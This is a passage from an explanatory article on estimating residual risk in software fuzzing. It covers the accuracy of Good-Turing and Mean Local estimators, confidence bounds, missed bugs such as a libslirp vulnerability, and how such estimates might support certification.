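| libpcap | −5.29 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| JsonCpp | −3.09 | 2.87 | 2.83 |
| libpng | −4.46 | 1.65 | 1.62 |
| Average | −3.42 | 1.85 | 1.52 |

The Reset estimator was too low on every program, on average by a factor of about 2,600. The Mean Local estimator was about 70 times too high, and its dependency-aware version about 33 times. In 2021, Reset had seemed too low only at times, and Böhme and colleagues had thought engineers could rely on the new estimators when deciding when to stop fuzzing. Mean Local's error is still in the safe direction, but an estimate 70 times too high is of little use for that decision.

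Ordinary relative error would have hidden Reset's failure. By that measure, Reset's error is about 0.9 on every program, while that of the dependency-aware Mean Local ranges from 1.35 to 7,354. An estimate can be thousands of times too high but never more than 100% too low, so a method that always estimated zero would have an error of only 1. Lee and Böhme therefore also report the error on a logarithmic scale.

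Mean Local sometimes gives estimates above 1, which cannot be probabilities. Its average absolute error was 4.60 on SQLite, 2.60 on libxml2 and 1.43 on FreeType, but two probabilities can differ by at most 1. The dependency-aware version averages local estimates that never exceed 1, so its result cannot exceed 1 either, and its error on SQLite was only 0.13. It hardly helped on zlib, JsonCpp and libpng, where the fuzzer kept adding seeds that it had not yet mutated. The estimator gives each of these seeds a high value because it lacks data on them.

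Another caution is that the reference value may be too high in greybox campaigns. In a blackbox campaign, every input in the continuation has the same chance of reaching something that the first n inputs did not. A greybox fuzzer mutates an input that finds a new branch, and each mutant that reaches the branch counts again. If the retest used the same definition as the blackbox test, as its description suggests, the reference is higher than the discovery probability for the very next input. Consistent with this, the average reference for SQLite was almost 0.1 in greybox campaigns, compared with 0.0001 in blackbox campaigns. Reset may therefore underestimate the true value by less than the table indicates, and Mean Local may overestimate it by more. The dependency-aware version still improves on the original Mean Local, since both were too high even by this reference.

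### Why Good-Turing errs in both directions

Good-Turing estimates were too high in the blackbox results but too low in the 2021 paper because two errors push them in opposite directions. Good-Turing estimates the coverage rate, which is far above the discovery probability when one discovery brings hundreds of new elements. This error is also present in greybox campaigns, but there adaptive bias lowers the estimate, and in the 2021 experiments it had the larger effect.

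The two errors do not reliably cancel, because one depends on how many elements a typical discovery brings and the other on how the fuzzer uses its new seeds. Correcting only one can make the estimate worse. The number of inputs with singletons never exceeds the number of singletons, so the plain dependency-aware estimate is never higher than Good-Turing's. If Good-Turing is already too low for a greybox campaign, the new estimator would be at least as far off. It also needs a correction for adaptive bias, which is why Lee and Böhme built it into Mean Local.

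### Independent checks from Sydney

Teams that included Böhme ran all these tests. A group at the University of Sydney has begun to check the statistical approach independently, although its members now include Liyanage, a co-author of the 2021 paper. The group's studies concern the total amount of reachable code and do not test the estimators of residual risk.

Two of these papers are registered reports, a format in which researchers publish their design before they have results. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) plan to generate large artificial programs whose reachable code is known by construction. They will check whether the true total lies within the 90% confidence intervals of twelve estimators. For 32 real programs, where nobody knows the total, they will vary the time interval used to group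 inputs, for example from 15 minutes to 60. The choice of interval is arbitrary, so a reliable estimate should hardly change.

Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) also give only a study design in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. They will test a proposal from Liyanage's 2023 doctoral thesis that adaptive bias becomes negligible once the number of elements with exactly one hit equals the number with exactly two. They plan to run AFL++ with and without coverage feedback and check whether the two estimates of the total number of reachable elements agree at that point.

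The proposal has a sound basis if all elements are equally likely. In a long campaign with an average of λ hits per element, the numbers of elements with no hits, one hit and two hits are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. When λ is 2, as many elements have one hit as have two, and there are twice as many singletons as unseen elements. The ratio of singletons to unseen elements continues to rise with λ. Real programs are much less even. For example, 1,000 elements might average two hits each while a million others are so rare that the campaign has reached only one of them. There would then be 272 elements with one hit and 271 with two, but about a million would remain unseen. Attanayake and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are possible, and their experiments should show whether they matter in practice.

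In a later study from the same group, *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) report that existing estimators can be inaccurate and unstable and often overestimate reachable coverage. In 2023 the false peaks had mostly been too low, so it is unclear whether the estimators tend to err high or low. The 2026 study also tested six families of probability distributions as models of how a fuzzer discovers coverage, and a closer fit to the data did not improve the estimates.

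## What an engineer may claim from a low estimate

*Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme's short research roadmap, describes the kind of assurance he had in mind. It begins with a meeting at a company whose main product, a blackbox fuzzer for network protocols, helps certify medical devices under the security standard IEC 62443-4-2. The certification scheme set neither a minimum amount of fuzzing nor a maximum acceptable residual risk. Each security researcher decided when to stop fuzzing, mostly from experience.

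Böhme wanted statistics to replace this judgement. The assessor would use the Good-Turing estimator to state how likely an attacker is to discover a vulnerability that the assessor missed, assuming the attacker has similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. The certification company would set thresholds for each level of risk, and the certificate would list the conditions under which its guarantee holds. The 2021 claim by Böhme and colleagues that an engineer can decide "with confidence" when to stop a greybox campaign depends on the same conditions and on a reliable correction for adaptive bias. In the later retest, both 2021 corrections were wrong by large factors.

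The assessor could also forecast what a longer campaign would achieve. The roadmap gives this formula for the discovery probability after m more inputs:

Forecast = (f₁/n) · (n · f₀ / (n · f₀ + f₁))ᵐ⁺¹

Here f₁ is the number of singletons and f₀ is the estimated number of species still missing. Suppose a blackbox campaign has 1,000,000 inputs, 20 singletons and ten species with exactly two hits. The Chao1 method estimates f₀ as 20² / (2 · 10) = 20, and the formula predicts that another million inputs will cut the discovery probability from 0.00002 to about 0.000007. If 2,000 much rarer species are missing instead, the probability will fall by only 1%. Estimates of f₀ are often far too low, so such a forecast can make further fuzzing look much more effective than it is.

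An older objection is that engineers cannot infer anything about untested inputs from test results. The roadmap cites the computer scientist John Rushby, who compared software with a bridge. A bridge behaves continuously, so engineers can test a few critical points and predict the rest, but a program can behave quite differently on two almost identical inputs. Böhme replies that the estimators do not assume continuity. He concedes that anyone can write a program with a branch that almost no input reaches, but says that typical programs are not like this. Such a branch hardly matters for the next random input anyway, though it matters a great deal if an attacker can learn how to reach it by reading the code.

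### Failures outside the fuzzer's reach or the oracle's

An estimate covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate, so it leaves out some bugs. The roadmap gives the example of an Android app that fails only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that cannot generate system events will never trigger this failure, however long it runs, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who can drain the battery.

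The oracle also limits what an engineer may claim. Jérémy Marchand of the security company Quarkslab documented a case in *Snapshotting our way to CVE-2026-9539* (2026). His fuzzer targeted libslirp, the default network library of the machine emulator QEMU. It triggered a serious vulnerability, but nobody noticed because the oracle did not report a failure. Two researchers at STAR Labs found the same bug independently and reported it around the same time, in May 2026.

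The bug lets a connection read data left over from other connections. Libslirp compared a position given in the incoming data with the size of an intermediate buffer instead of the amount of valid data stored for the connection. It could then subtract 2,048 from 8 in a variable that cannot hold negative numbers, giving about four billion. Further checks kept the resulting reads inside a 128-kibibyte buffer the library had allocated, so AddressSanitizer did not report them.

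UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, a related tool, does report the faulty subtraction if the engineer switches on its check for integer overflow. That check also flags harmless arithmetic, which someone then has to review and suppress. Libslirp's own fuzzers had missed the bug because the one aimed at this part of the code failed to open and connect to sockets.

Marchand does not give a residual-risk estimate, but in his case one would have gone wrong because each input that leaked data would have counted as clean. More such inputs would have lowered the estimate. An engineer with a low estimate from such a campaign could claim only that failures AddressSanitizer can detect are rare.

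Some failures have no oracle because nobody knows yet that they are failures. In *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* (2025), Böhme cites speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it is clear whether they are needed. Engineers regarded this as a way to make processors faster until researchers showed that the timing could reveal secrets. He concludes that no software system can be guaranteed free of security flaws.

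The estimate does not measure harm. A bug that leaks passwords and one that only stops the program contribute equally to it if the fuzzer triggers them equally often. A low estimate is also not a failure rate in everyday use, because the fuzzer's inputs differ from those of ordinary users. To estimate that rate, engineers would need data from real use. In *Statistical Reasoning About Programs*, Böhme (2022) proposes collecting such data from the executions that users generate across large fleets of machines.

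### Bugs in code the campaign has already covered

The discovery probability includes bugs in covered code, because triggering one counts as a discovery. But Lee and Böhme calculate their estimates from coverage elements alone, so the singletons carry no information about a bug in code the fuzzer reaches all the time.

Consider a blackbox campaign with 1,000,000 independent inputs, no failure and no singletons. The Good-Turing estimate is zero, and so is the dependency-aware one. Now suppose that three inputs in a million trigger a bug in a branch that half of all inputs reach. The chance that the campaign misses it is

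(1 − 0.000003)¹·⁰⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 5%

At 1,000 inputs a second, about one such campaign in twenty would miss a bug that the fuzzer triggers every five or six minutes on average.

A smoothing rule avoids the estimate of zero. In the example, Laplace's rule and the minimum of one singleton that Lee and Böhme use both give about one in a million, which is more sensible than zero but only a third of the true risk.

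A confidence bound is a more direct answer. It is the largest failure probability that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean campaign. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, or three in a million here. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. The engineer can then claim that if the risk were higher than this, the campaign would very probably have found a failure. The bound does not depend on coverage, so it includes bugs in code the campaign has already covered. It also holds if the engineer decides during the campaign when to stop. If the true failure probability is p, the bound can be too low only after about 3/p inputs without a failure, and the chance of such a run is at most 5% whatever the engineer does afterwards.

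For a blackbox fuzzer, this bound is often better than the Good-Turing estimate. With 20 singletons after a million inputs and no bugs, Good-Turing gives an upper bound on the risk of 20 in a million, while the absence of bugs alone gives three in a million with 95% confidence. An assessor with a blackbox fuzzer, like the one in the roadmap, could therefore certify a lower risk without coverage data. Singletons still help to decide whether more fuzzing is likely to reach new code.

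In a greybox campaign, the bound of 3/n applies only to the average failure probability over the inputs so far. After 100 million inputs without a failure, the bound is three in 100 million, even if a new seed has just raised the risk for the next input to 1 in 20,000. Coverage data is more useful here because it can show that the fuzzer is still reaching new code. But no estimator based on coverage alone can rule out a bug in covered code that a new seed has made more likely to trigger.

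### From the next input to a whole attack

An attacker will run more than one input. If each input independently triggers a failure with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. At 1,000 inputs a second, a machine runs 86.4 million inputs a day, which gives these chances:

| Risk per input | Within a day | Within a week | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 58% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
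| 1 in a billion | 8% | 45% | 93% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.9% | 6% | 23% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.009% | 0.06% | 0.3% |

The strictest threshold that Lee and Böhme tested was one in 100 million. If the residual risk were that high, an attacker with one machine would probably find a bug within a day. The true risk can be much lower than the discovery probability, as it was in their test on known bugs, but the engineer cannot know by how much. A greybox attacker may also do better than the table suggests, because the chance of finding a bug with each input can rise as the fuzzer adds seeds.

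The roadmap's claim about an attacker with "similar or less resources" is therefore too strong if it refers to a whole attack. By Laplace's reasoning, the chance of at least one failure in the next m inputs after n clean ones is m/(n + m + 1), which is about 50% if the attacker runs as many inputs as the assessor did. Laplace's starting assumption is crude, and this figure is probably too high for mature software. But the data alone cannot rule out a higher one. If the failure probability were at the 95% bound of 3/n, this attacker would have a 95% chance of success.

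To claim with 95% confidence that an attacker has at most a 1% chance of finding a bug, the assessor must run about 300 times as many inputs as the attacker will, without finding one. If the attacker runs one machine for a year at 1,000 inputs a second, the assessor needs about 300 such machines for a year. A certificate should therefore state the number of inputs the attacker is assumed to run, as well as the probability of finding a bug per input.

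### Attackers with more machines or a better fuzzer

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how much an attacker gains from extra machines. They used more than four processor-years of campaigns in which the greybox fuzzers LibFuzzer and AFL tested almost 300 open-source programs. To simulate more machines, they divided the recorded times by the number of machines, so eight minutes on one machine became one minute on eight. This assumes that the machines share every new seed immediately and without overhead, which favours the attacker.

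With twice the machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. Finding new bugs takes many more machines, because each doubling adds only about the same number of them. For the known vulnerabilities in 25 test programs, a straight line on a logarithmic scale of machines explained more than 97% of the variation. Böhme and Falk explain this by the fact that some bugs are much more likely to be found than others. Each doubling lets the fuzzer find slightly rarer bugs, and in their simulations the gains from many such bugs add up to a steady increase.

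They illustrate the law with an imaginary case. Google finds no more bugs in a month on 25,000 machines, so it uses 100 times as many for another month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. By the same law, an attacker with 100 times as many machines as this larger fleet would find at most about five more. For an attacker with twice as many machines as Google's larger fleet, the paper gives a chance of about 15% or less of finding one. That seems to be a mistake, because a factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, so five bugs amount to 0.75 per doubling. The 15% would fit if the larger fleet had found one bug instead of five.

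The law is good news for a defender who has already used a lot of computing power, but it concerns the number of new bugs found when many remain. Böhme and Falk point out that it fails if only one bug is left or if all bugs are equally likely to be found. The chance of finding one particular bug grows almost in proportion to the number of machines until that chance reaches about 63%. If one input in a billion triggers the last bug, an attacker who runs a million inputs has a 0.1% chance of finding it, and one who runs 100 million has almost a 10% chance. A defender whose campaign found no bugs cannot tell from that result whether the law applies.

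Long-term trends can also change. When the researchers extended AFL's campaigns on libxml2 to three months, coverage grew along one straight line and then along a steeper one.

The attacker in these calculations uses the same fuzzer as the defender. Cornelius Aschermann, one of several practitioners whose comments appear in the paper, objected that better mutations and feedback can reduce the computing power needed to find a bug "by orders of magnitude". For instance, a fuzzer that uses the grammar of a file format covers more code with much less computing power. Böhme and Falk agree that better fuzzers are the way forward. A certificate's condition that attackers use a "similar or less efficient" fuzzer is therefore hard to rely on, since the assessor cannot control what they will use.

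In his 2025 essay, Böhme judges security by the cost of an attack. A residual risk of one in a billion means that this fuzzer needs a billion inputs on average to trigger a failure. At 1,000 inputs a second, that takes less than twelve days on one machine, which is cheap. An attacker may have an even cheaper method than fuzzing, so Böhme looks to people with a strong incentive to break the system. He calls reports of successful attacks "the only reliable signal" of how strong the defences currently are. If a company offers a reward for vulnerabilities and receives no reports, he argues, its system is at least as secure as the reward is high. This argument assumes that capable people have tried, and it relies much less on statistics than the assurance he proposed in 2018.

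### Use in practice

There appears to be no documented case of a certifier or company relying on a residual-risk estimate to approve a product. Industry has adopted Böhme's fuzzers more readily. His fuzzer Entropic runs on the large fuzzing platforms of Google and Microsoft, according to a talk notice from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. In *Program Vulnerabilities*, an article for the Max Planck Society, Brandstetter also reports collaborations with Bosch and Oracle Labs but does not mention residual-risk estimates.

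The closest example is a method from an applied research project at the German organisation Fraunhofer, presented in *Towards the Absence of Bugs* (Barakat, 2022). It begins with warnings from static analysis, which examines code without running it and raises many false alarms. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions, then tries to construct inputs that would trigger each suspected flaw. The warning is a false alarm if no such input can exist, and the flaw is real if a test triggers it. The Good-Turing estimator helps to sort the undecided warnings into classes of low and medium residual risk.

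Barakat advises engineers to use only relative values of the estimate, allow a calibration period, and stop testing when the values no longer change much. This can save time, but stable values do not show that the risk is below any particular threshold.

The relative values of estimates could also help divide machine time between programs. In 2018, Böhme criticised OSS-Fuzz for giving each project roughly the same time, although some campaigns stopped making progress within hours and others kept making progress for days. A wrong estimate would do less damage in allocating time than on a certificate, because the service could correct the allocation as the campaigns continue. The service would still need to be careful with estimates from greybox fuzzers, which can be nearly right for one program and hundreds of times too high for another.
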